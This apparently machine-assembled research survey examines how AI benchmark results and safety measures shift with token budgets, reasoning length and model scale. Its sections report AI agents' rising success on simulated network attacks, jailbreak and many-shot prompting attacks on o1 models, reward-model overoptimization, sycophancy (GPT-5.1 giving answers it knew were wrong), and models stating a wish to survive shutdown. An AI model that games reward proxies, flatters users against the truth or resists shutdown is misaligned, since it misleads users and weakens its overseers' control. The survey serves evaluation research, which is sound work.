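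HealthBench's plateau applies to one long run per task. A tester can instead divide the same total budget among ten shorter, independent runs and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. With a total budget of 10 million tokens, this raised the HealthBench success rate from 50% to 78%, with success defined as scoring above the median run. The rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Parallel runs can therefore raise the success rate considerably even when making a single run longer does not. A user would still have to work out which of the ten answers is right.

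### Cyberattacks with no plateau, then with two

AISI had been making stronger claims about cybersecurity since March 2026. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models had gained less from large budgets, which is partly why evaluators had thought small budgets were enough. AISI warned that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely, that the curves and plateaus might shift with more data, and that other evaluators' results suggested the pattern might not hold for all software tasks.

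In the same month, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models on two simulated networks, one for a 32-step corporate attack called The Last Ones and the other for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. They reported log-linear scaling with "no observed plateau", and gains of up to 59% when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million.

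The 59% is almost certainly a relative gain. On The Last Ones, 59 percentage points would be 19 extra steps, and the best single run completed 22. To gain that much on average, a model would have to complete only about 3 steps at 10 million tokens and then match the best run every time at 100 million. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens. If the 59% refers to that model, its average rose to about 15.6 steps, a gain of 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget.

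Three months later, the oldest and newest of the five models on The Last Ones, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, counted as flat under AISI's plateau rule. AISI thinks they stopped improving for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early in the attack and couldn't use the extra tokens, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps and had little left to gain. The other three models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

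The June result doesn't show that the March one was wrong. Mythos Preview came out after the March study, and a model can improve log-linearly over one range of budgets and then reach the end of the test. "No observed plateau" described certain models at budgets of up to 100 million tokens. A forecaster who treated it as a general property of AI agents would have been wrong about Mythos Preview and would have expected Sonnet 4.5 to keep improving after it had stopped.

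With only five runs per model, one extra step in one run during the last doubling is enough to change a curve's label from flat to rising.

The choice of metric matters here, as it did for training compute. AISI found that no model could finish the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who counted only finished attacks at 1 million and 10 million tokens would have found none at either budget, and might have concluded that the budget made no difference. Counting completed steps would have shown progress at much smaller budgets.

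Even when a curve keeps rising, the extra tokens may not be worth their price. Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. For the earlier invented pair, suppose that failed attempts always use their whole budget. With a cap of 1 million tokens, the model succeeds 40% of the time and uses at most 2.5 million tokens per success. With a cap of 10 million, it succeeds 60% of the time and uses at least 6.7 million tokens per success. The higher cap raises the score by 20 points but more than doubles the tokens used per success. An attacker who needs to get into one particular network may gladly spend that much.

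### A larger budget makes progress look faster

Evaluators often summarize a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks the model completes at a stated success rate. On the Cyber CTFs, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of the best current models was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The twentyfold increase in tokens made the horizon about seven times as long, which is equivalent to about 4.5 times for each tenfold increase. With the same increase in tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

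Small token budgets reduce measured performance most on long tasks. AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it, across 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to the human time, with a lot of scatter. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore doesn't affect short tasks but prevents models from finishing long ones, including those near a strong model's time horizon. The human times are also rough estimates. Folkerts and colleagues estimate that The Last Ones would take an expert 14 hours, while AISI's later summary gives about 20.

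The budget affects the trend as well as the level. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend in frontier time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate also held over the past year, the rest follows by arithmetic:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Effect of the larger budget |
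|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier horizon a year earlier | 20 minutes | 50 minutes | 2.4 times as long |
| Current frontier horizon | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7 times as long |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months | 2.9 months | |

The trend steepens because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. If the larger budget had lengthened every model's horizon sevenfold, the two trends would be parallel on a logarithmic axis, with the same doubling time.

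The June study supports this for cybersecurity. It measured how fast each model's score rose once the model had begun to solve tasks. On the Cyber CTFs, this slope was almost always higher for newer models (a rank correlation of 0.94 with release date). The correlation was 0.60 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, each with six models, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, so a larger budget might not steepen the trend in other fields. Average scores also hide declines on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

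The two doubling times apply to different budgets. The trend at 2.5 million tokens describes what someone can do cheaply, and the trend at 50 million is more relevant to a well-funded attacker. But runs at the larger limit cost AISI only about $10 on average, so an attacker wouldn't need a large budget to use it.

If another 20-fold increase in budget, to 1 billion tokens, again raised the horizon sevenfold, the best models would manage tasks of almost 100 hours, but this figure rests on two budgets and an assumed power law. Even the 14-hour horizon comes from fitting a formula to the success rates. Budgets of 1 billion tokens deserve some consideration, since AISI cites a test by Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to that many to make progress on rebuilding software that would take an engineer weeks. AISI lists estimating high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question.

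## Whether safety measures can reverse direction between two levels

AISI's cumulative curves can't fall, but few safety measures have that guarantee. An attack may fail at low and high reasoning budgets but succeed at a medium one. If a curve bends but never reverses, comparing two levels still gives the right direction. If it reverses, as the U-shaped task scores do, the comparison can show a rise, a fall or no change, depending on which levels the tester picks.

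### A reward that rises and then falls

Training on human preferences is a well-measured example. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimize a language model to score well on it. The reward model's score is the *proxy reward*, and the *true reward* is how good the answers really are. Because the proxy is imperfect, a language model that is optimized enough starts to exploit its errors, and the true reward falls. Researchers call this *overoptimization*.

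Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI on GPT-3 models. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and check proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. One of their two optimization methods was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

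They plotted the true reward against the distance from the starting model,

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the output probabilities of the optimized model $\pi$ differ from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{init}}$. For best-of-n, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d(a - bd)$$

The constant $a$ is the initial gain per unit of distance, and $b$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that gain. The reward starts at zero by definition.

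If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the true reward peaks at $d = a/2b = 5$, where it is 2.5, and is back to zero at $d = 10$. Three testers could then reach three different conclusions:

| Levels of $d$ | True reward | Change | Apparent effect of optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 0.9 and 2.5 | +1.6 | Helps |
| 2 and 8 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0 | None |
| 5 and 9 | 2.5 and 0.9 | −1.6 | Hurts |

The average slope between any two levels on this curve is

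$$\frac{R(d_2) - R(d_1)}{d_2 - d_1} = a - b(d_1 + d_2)$$

The change in true reward from the lower level to the higher one is positive when the midpoint of the two levels lies below the peak and negative when it lies above. Its sign therefore shows only which side of the peak the midpoint is on. The reversal can't be detected from the proxy reward, which kept rising in Gao and colleagues' experiments after the true reward had started to fall.

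The distance $d$ measures optimization pressure (how far optimization has moved the model), not compute. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ is about 2.4 with 1,000 answers per question and 3.2 with 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. Reaching $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion answers, so the example's constants are only illustrative. In reinforcement learning, the other method, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ is roughly proportional to steps. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much optimization different methods apply, because a change unrelated to the reward can also move the model a long way.

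### Two results are enough if the formula is right

The best-of-n formula has only two unknown constants because its starting value is known to be zero, so even the misleading pair of results at 2 and 8 is enough to determine the whole curve. The two results give $2a - 4b = 1.6$ and $8a - 64b = 1.6$, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. A tester who trusts the formula can then locate the peak at 5 without measuring near it.

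For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that $R(d) = d(a - b \ln d)$ fitted better. Fitting this formula to the same two results puts the peak at 4.7 instead of 5 and its height at 2.0 instead of 2.5. The formulas disagree more outside the measured range. At $d = 12$, the best-of-n formula gives −2.4 and the reinforcement-learning formula gives +0.3.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is fairly good, because Gao and colleagues proposed it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. However, this extended $d$ by only about a third. They also expect that the formulas could break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

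A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found overoptimization in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments of which answer was better in place of the true reward. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The rise and fall therefore occurs with more than one training method, though both studies used an AI model as the judge.

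Gao and colleagues optimized language models of two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both sizes. They listed testing only two sizes as a limitation, since they could have missed a trend.

### Longer reasoning, worse answers

Increasing the inference budget can also produce reversals. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which reasoning models get worse as they reason for longer. They tested three models from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and three with open weights. In "Misleading Math", the prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. "Misleading Python" uses irrelevant code instead.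 The other tasks were predicting students' grades, solving logic puzzles, and 15 sets of questions about safety-related attitudes.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the *controlled* setup, they asked Claude and the open models to use a stated number of tokens, from zero to 16,384, and ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort. In the *natural* setup, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length.

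| Task | Model | Set-up | Shortest reasoning | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | Claude Opus 4 | Both | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Misleading Math, five distractors | DeepSeek R1 | Natural | 70% | 30% |
| Misleading Python | Claude Opus 4 | Controlled | Nearly 100% | About 80% |
| Survival Instinct | Claude Sonnet 4 | Controlled | 60% | 47% |
| Survival Instinct | OpenAI o3 | Controlled | 72% | 76% |

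Survival Instinct measures how often models express no wish to survive when asked how they feel about being shut down. With 953 questions, the margin of error on Sonnet 4's 13-point drop is about 4 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the answers are stated preferences, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether those preferences were real. Gema and colleagues singled out this task because its trends were clear. More than half of the 135 combinations of safety task and model showed no trend or had already reached their limit.

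Testing two levels of reasoning would have been enough to find Opus 4's steady decline on Misleading Math. On the logic puzzles in the controlled set-up, however, its accuracy rose with moderate reasoning, fell, and then recovered at longer lengths. The paper's summary table marks this with a single upward arrow, which is fair for the whole range but hides the dip. A tester who happened to choose the first peak and the bottom of the dip would have reported that more reasoning lowers accuracy.

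When Gema and colleagues switched reasoning on, several models scored lower on questions about corrigibility, which is a model's willingness to accept changes to its goals. Their scores then stayed mostly level as reasoning got longer. Comparing no reasoning with 16,384 tokens would correctly show the drop, but comparing 1,024 tokens with 16,384 would also be correct in showing almost no change, because the drop had already happened by 1,024 tokens.

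### Does the length cause the errors?

In the natural set-up, all nine models did worse on the logic puzzles when their answers were longer, including some that improved with length in the controlled set-up. One explanation is that mistakes make answers longer. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a hypothesis from earlier work that short answers come from runs where the model starts on the right path, while long ones come from runs where it makes a mistake and has trouble recovering. Longer answers would then be less accurate even if giving the model more tokens did no harm.

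Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but the tester still hasn't set the resource level, so the natural results are weak evidence about what a larger budget would do. The controlled results are better evidence, although the prompt, unusually, required the model to use all its tokens. When Gema and colleagues told models that they needn't use the whole budget, Claude models still got worse on Misleading Math, and OpenAI's models stayed highly accurate.

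*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural set-up on four other benchmarks. Without distracting material, accuracy fell as answers got longer on two of them, including a test of social bias, and rose on the other two. With distracting material, it fell on all four for every model tested. This supports the idea that irrelevant material matters, but the study has the same weakness because it also sorted answers by length.

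Training can remove a reversal. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model's accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning before training, but climbed to a peak of 76.5% after the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning. Simple prompting can also help, as Gema and colleagues found that showing models 8 or 16 example students largely stopped longer reasoning from harming the grade predictions.

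Another objection is that "more inference compute" covers several resources. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that extending one chain of reasoning, sampling many answers and searching over partial answers shouldn't count as a single budget, because they fail in different ways. For example, AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* capped the reasoning in each model call at 16,000 tokens, the point where accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks, yet scores on that exam kept rising with total budgets far above that. Accuracy can peak at a certain amount of reasoning per call and still rise with the total token budget.

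### Robustness to attack

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) covers enough levels of reasoning to check what comparing only the lowest and highest would have shown. Forty people tried to make OpenAI's o1-preview break its content rules at five levels, without knowing which level they faced. These testers found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four.

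| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |

Levels 1 and 5 alone give the right direction on both measures. So does any other pair of levels for the transferred attacks, and eight of the ten possible pairs give the right direction for the number of attempts. The two exceptions, levels 2 and 3 and levels 2 and 4, show small declines that are probably noise. If every attempt at a level has the same chance of success, an average of about 16 attempts per success, based on 20 successes, has a standard error of about 3.5. Even the doubling from 11.0 to 22.6 is only just over two standard errors of the difference.

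Comparing only the endpoints hides where the decline happened. The success rate of transferred attacks fell by 17 points in total, 15 of them by level 3. Someone deciding whether to pay for level 5 instead of level 3 would overestimate the added benefit if they relied on the average drop per level.

In another test from the same paper, someone who compared only the lowest and highest amounts of reasoning could miss the danger entirely, because the model looks safe at both. The attacker fills the prompt with examples in which the answer to an arithmetic problem is seven times the correct value, hoping that the model will copy the pattern. With very little reasoning, o1-mini didn't fall for the attack, and Zaremba and colleagues think it lacked the compute to follow the pattern. With somewhat more reasoning, the attack succeeded more often, and with much more, its success rate fell towards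 zero.

Whether more reasoning raises or lowers robustness can also depend on what the attacker sees. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed on open models that more reasoning can improve robustness, but found that it consistently reduces robustness when attackers can read the intermediate steps. Testing twenty different amounts of reasoning, all hidden from the attacker, would not have revealed this. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference compute helps most in models that are already robust, so its effect in one model is a poor guide to its effect in another.

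*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on ten sizes of the Pythia model family, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models to classify text, then counted how often adding gibberish-like text turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% against the largest, so comparing those two would show the general improvement. But on spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 123.7 million. Comparing only those two would suggest that increasing a model's size 54-fold makes it more vulnerable.

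Howe and colleagues found that larger models were no more robust on a task about word length, but that robustness improved steadily with size when harmful requests were sent to a different family, Qwen2.5, whose models had received safety training. Neither result describes robustness in general. They also criticize a 2022 study for using three model sizes, which they consider too few to identify a clear trend.

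### Truthfulness and sycophancy

Early results suggested that scale made some forms of dishonesty worse. Gema and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which larger models were more prone to falsehoods on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found a similar pattern in *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer.

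Recent studies mostly find the opposite. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions, including Llama 3 models at four sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more accurate and less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. But they were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user made a wrong suggestion, so the effect of size depends on the measure used. Perez and colleagues' finding could still hold for the older models they tested and for questions of opinion. Plotting the two results on one curve would mix the effects of size with those of different training and questions.

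*Perturbation Probing* (2026) gives figures for five Qwen models, using a score on which higher values mean stronger resistance to sycophancy.

| Model | Parameters | Resistance score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 2.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 6.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 13.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 13.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 19.34 |

Comparing any two models of different sizes, including the smallest and largest, gives the right direction. A log-linear line through the smallest and largest models predicts 13.4 for the 7-billion model, close to the measured 13.7. At 4 billion, it predicts 8.6, but the two models of that size scored 6.4 and 13.1. The gap of almost 7 points between their scores comes from differences other than size, so no curve based on size alone could fit both.

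*SycoPhantasy* (2026) found an even more regular pattern in small models that score images of fantasy characters. Sycophancy fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (correlation −0.96), so comparing two well-separated sizes would probably have been enough to show the direction. However, the reported statistics imply that only six models were tested. *SyPS* (2026), which measures how much social cues in a prompt sway a model, found the lowest sensitivity in a model with 70 billion parameters, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion. Comparing two of those mid-sized models could easily show sensitivity either rising or falling with size.

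*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) compares two models on 100 hard arithmetic problems with wrong hints. GPT-3.5 never followed the hint, while the much newer GPT-5.1 did so 8 times. The difference is statistically significant, and the paper presents it as a sign that more capable models can be more sycophantic. But on an easier set, GPT-3.5 followed the hint 24–32% of the time.

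*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) explains the zero by arguing that a weak model can't construct a justification for a wrong hint on a hard problem. That would make it another case, like o1-mini with little reasoning, where a model looks safe because it is less capable. But the paper's own examples fit this explanation poorly. In the eight failures, GPT-5.1 typically found the correct answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and gave the hinted answer anyway, which requires no justification. Whatever the reason for the zero, the apparent rise depends on the choice of problems. On the easier set, GPT-5.1 would have to give in more than 24–32% of the time for the same two models to show sycophancy getting worse.

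## Whether a ranking made at small scale holds at large scale

A developer choosing between two sets of training text needs to know only which will produce the better model, not the score each will produce. The usual shortcut is to train a small model on each set and choose the set that gives the better result. This requires only one resource level per option, and it works whenever the ranking stays the same as models grow.

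### Twenty-five datasets at fourteen sizes

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a small-scale ranking usually holds at large scale. Developers normally train only the winner at full size, so they don't find out whether a loser would have overtaken it. Magnusson's group instead trained models on all 25 of their datasets at each of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The datasets included well-known web collections, mixtures of them, and versions with stricter or looser quality filters. The group used three random seeds (different starting values and data orders) for each dataset and size, which made 1,050 models.

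DataDecide compared 25 datasets, which make 300 pairs, and counted a dataset as the better of a pair if its 1-billion-parameter models scored higher on average across ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models identified the better one in about 80% of pairs, or roughly 240, compared with about 150 for random guessing. Based on the listed model sizes and token counts, a large run took about 52 times as much compute as a small one, so trying all 25 datasets at the small size takes about half as much compute as one large run.

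How often small models correctly predict the ranking at large scale varies a lot by benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they could predict it with about a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute. On BoolQ, the predictions were hardly better than chance until they came from partly trained copies of the large models themselves.

Whether a ranking holds also depends on the metric. Small models can barely solve coding problems, so their pass rates on two coding benchmarks were almost useless for predicting how datasets would rank at large scale. When Magnusson and colleagues instead ranked datasets by the probability the small models gave to the correct answer, they got about 80% of pairs right. The same change didn't help on two math benchmarks. Loss on generic text is not a safe substitute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026)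 notes that it tracks benchmark performance poorly when datasets differ.

The 80% is an average over easy pairs, whose datasets have little in common, and hard pairs, whose datasets are the same collection with slightly different filters. Some of the 60 or so errors may also come from noise in the large models' scores. On a single benchmark, those scores had a standard deviation between seeds of up to 2 points for some datasets. If two datasets truly differ by 1 point and both have a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing averages of three runs each picks the wrong winner about 27% of the time, though a developer who chose the worse dataset would lose only about 1 point.

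A more serious limitation is that the researchers set the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's parameters) by a formula based on model size and did not tune it for each dataset. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that even small changes in learning rate can reverse a ranking of datasets made with small models. The 80% figure applies to developers who train on every dataset with the same settings, but may not apply to those who tune the settings for each one.

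### Why fitted curves did no better

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small model sizes and ranking the datasets by their predicted scores at 1 billion parameters. The standard version fits loss as a power law in compute with a floor, then converts loss to accuracy with an S-curve. For the same total compute, none of the eight was more accurate than ranking the datasets by their results at a single small size.

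In principle, a curve fitted across several sizes can predict that one dataset will overtake another, which a ranking at one size can't do. But the fit has to split its compute among those sizes, and extrapolation magnifies the noise in each of them. Even when the researchers fitted all 13 sizes below the target, which together used about 79% of the target's compute, the standard version missed the final scores by 3.1 points on average and the best version by 2.6. Errors of that size don't change the ranking if they are the same for every dataset, but if they differ, they can easily reverse the order of two datasets with close scores.

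The worst version missed by 65 points. It had separate terms for parameters and training tokens, but the experiment always used roughly 100 tokens per parameter. Because the two rose together, the data did little to separate their effects, much as data from only two levels can't separate a squared term from a constant.

The success of the single-size ranking suggests that few datasets overtook each other between 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Yet Magnusson and colleagues report that the measured curves often cross, and that real crossings are hard to tell from noise. A better method of fitting the curves might still beat the single-size ranking.

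Another option is to model performance as a function of the proportions of different sources in the training data, rather than of scale. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) did this, and its predicted order matched the observed one for 93.7% of pairs of mixtures at 1 billion parameters. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 80%, because it comes from mixtures of the same sources rather than from 25 separately built datasets.

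### When two curves cross

Suppose method A's loss falls from 3.00 to 2.70 over a tenfold increase in compute, while method B's falls from 3.10 to 2.75. A is ahead at both levels, but its lead has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.05. If both curves are straight on a logarithmic compute axis, the distance from the upper level to the crossing is

$$\frac{\text{lead at upper level}}{\text{lead at lower level} - \text{lead at upper level}} = \frac{0.05}{0.10 - 0.05} = 1 \text{ tenfold increase.}$$

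Both methods then have a loss of 2.40, and B is better from there on. Other shapes through the same four results give different answers:

| Assumed curves | A after another tenfold increase | B after another tenfold increase | Beyond the tested range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 2.40 | 2.40 | B overtakes A at 10 times the compute |
| A straight, B a power law with a floor of 2.70 | 2.40 | 2.71 | They never meet |
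| A a power law with a floor of 2.65, B straight | 2.66 | 2.40 | B overtakes A at 1.5 times the compute |

If B's loss has a floor of 2.70, A stays ahead at every larger budget as long as A's loss never rises. B would then lead inside the tested range, between about 2.2 and 4.6 times the lower level, though by less than 0.01. Two methods can therefore rank the same way at both tested levels and the opposite way in between.

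Noise also moves the crossing a long way. If B's upper result were 2.74 instead of 2.75, the straight lines would cross at about 4.6 times the compute, and if it were 2.76, they would cross at about 32 times. Two levels per method are still more useful than one because they show whether the leader's advantage is growing or shrinking, even if they can't reliably show where the lines cross.

### Recipes that lead early and lose later

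Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found crossings like these when training models on math problems. Their S-curves have separate constants for how quickly a recipe improves and for the pass rate it eventually approaches. A limit of about 14,000 tokens per attempt gave faster early progress than a limit of 32,000, but the longer limit eventually gave a higher pass rate. Small batches also did better at first, but larger ones overtook them.

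Khatri and colleagues therefore chose between options mainly by their fitted ceilings, not by which was ahead. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. That gain is large compared with the margin of error on a ceiling, which they estimated at about 2 points from three runs of their final recipe. However, the same change made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the improved recipe was in place, although it did help a larger model. So a ranking of components can depend on the rest of the recipe as well as on scale.

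The forecasts extended only to about two to three times the compute used to fit the curves. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) closely predicted results at 16,000, and a curve fitted up to 50,000 predicted the result at 100,000. For the larger model, the curve was extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000. The predictions were also close only for recipes whose training stayed stable.

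The best way to filter training text may also change with scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept different shares of them. Keeping only the top 3% worked best with small amounts of compute, but lighter filtering overtook it as compute grew. The paper estimates that the best share to keep rises from 3% at $10^{20}$ FLOP to 30% at $10^{23}$ FLOP. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough compute and scarce data, not filtering at all works best.

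*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), however, tested a different kind of quality filter and found no clear link between compute and the best share after accounting for noise. It suggests that the earlier paper may have found a trend because it relied on extrapolation. The two results could both be right because the filters work differently, but a developer shouldn't treat the rise from 3% to 30% as a general rule.

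### Gains that shrink, and gains that grow

An *optimizer* is the rule that turns each batch of training data into an update of the model's parameters. AdamW has long been the standard, and many papers claim that a new optimizer trains models up to twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives at four model sizes, tuning each optimizer carefully. They measured speed-up by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

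The best alternatives to AdamW were 1.4 times as fast as it was with models of about 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size they still had lower loss but no longer scored better on benchmarks. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon, one of the leading alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues didn't test that prediction, and it depends on a small difference between two extrapolated curves.

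In the same experiments, the order also reversed in two other ways. Muon did best with moderate amounts of data per parameter, but another optimizer, Soap, overtook it when there was much more. Rankings could also change near the end of a single run as the learning rate fell, so comparing half-trained models can identify the wrong optimizer as best. Poor tuning of AdamW explains many of the larger claimed speedups over it. In one widely used recipe, adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast.

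Tuning may also explain some of the shrinkage. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that optimizers like Muon keep their advantage if developers adjust the training settings correctly as models grow. Each rule for adjusting the settings produces its own scaling curve, so the dispute is partly about which curves to compare.

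Some gains grow with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A small-scale test would have ranked the two designs correctly but greatly understated the transformer's advantage at larger scale.

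The difference matters for estimates of algorithmic progress, which is how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at under 100-fold for small models but 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets. Most of the post-transformer changes they tested gave gains of less than 2-fold, with little sign that the gains depended on scale. A single multiplier for a decade of progress therefore means little unless it is stated with the level of compute it applies to.

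The larger figure is much less certain than the smaller one. The experiments used models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest would have used about $10^{17}$ FLOP. Reaching the 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP means extending the curves across about five tenfold increases in compute, so a small error in the LSTM's slope becomes a large error in the ratio.

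*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favored large scales but suggests this may be because researchers were scaling up and developed methods suited to larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms would hurt small models but help large ones. Developers who discard every algorithm that does worse at small scale would miss these.

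### Where to put the normalization layers

Transformers contain normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a stable range. The original design placed them after each block's main computation (*post-norm*), while most later models place them before it (*pre-norm*). An influential 2019 study favored pre-norm in most settings but found post-norm better for machine translation with plenty of data. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm.

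Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried to find the answer with little compute. They trained both designs at 4 million and 34 million parameters, fitted scaling laws, and checked them at 134 million. They tried at least 128 combinations of training settings for each design and size, because small models are so sensitive to these settings. Pre-norm scaled better over the whole range, a roughly thousandfold increase in compute.

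Beyond that range, the forecast depended on the floors. Post-norm appeared to win eventually if Lourie and colleagues let each design have its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they assumed a shared one. Any comparison extrapolated far enough becomes a comparison of floors, and the floor estimates varied widely between samples of runs. The researchers sensibly gave more weight to the results near the data and to post-norm being harder to tune at every size.

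This is good evidence that careful small experiments can recover a known answer, but the researchers knew the answer in advance. Someone comparing the same two forecasts in 2018 would have had less reason to prefer the one with a shared floor. Khatri and colleagues could rely more on fitted ceilings because their training curves had already begun to level off, which is when estimates of a ceiling become useful.

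### How far rankings have held

The distances below are in training compute. For the optimizers and the LSTM comparison, they assume that data grew in proportion to model size.

| Choice | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web-text datasets | 52-fold | About 80% of pairs kept their order |
| Best new optimizers against AdamW | About 85-fold | Order held on loss, but the speed-up shrank from 1.4 to 1.1 |
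| Transformer against LSTM | About 160-fold | Order held and the advantage grew |
| Pre-norm against post-norm | About 1,000-fold | Pre-norm scaled better over the range |
| Reinforcement-learning recipes | 2- to 3-fold | Fitted curves forecast well, but some early leaders lost |
| Strictness of data filters | 1,000-fold | Best choice changed in one study, with no clear trend in another |

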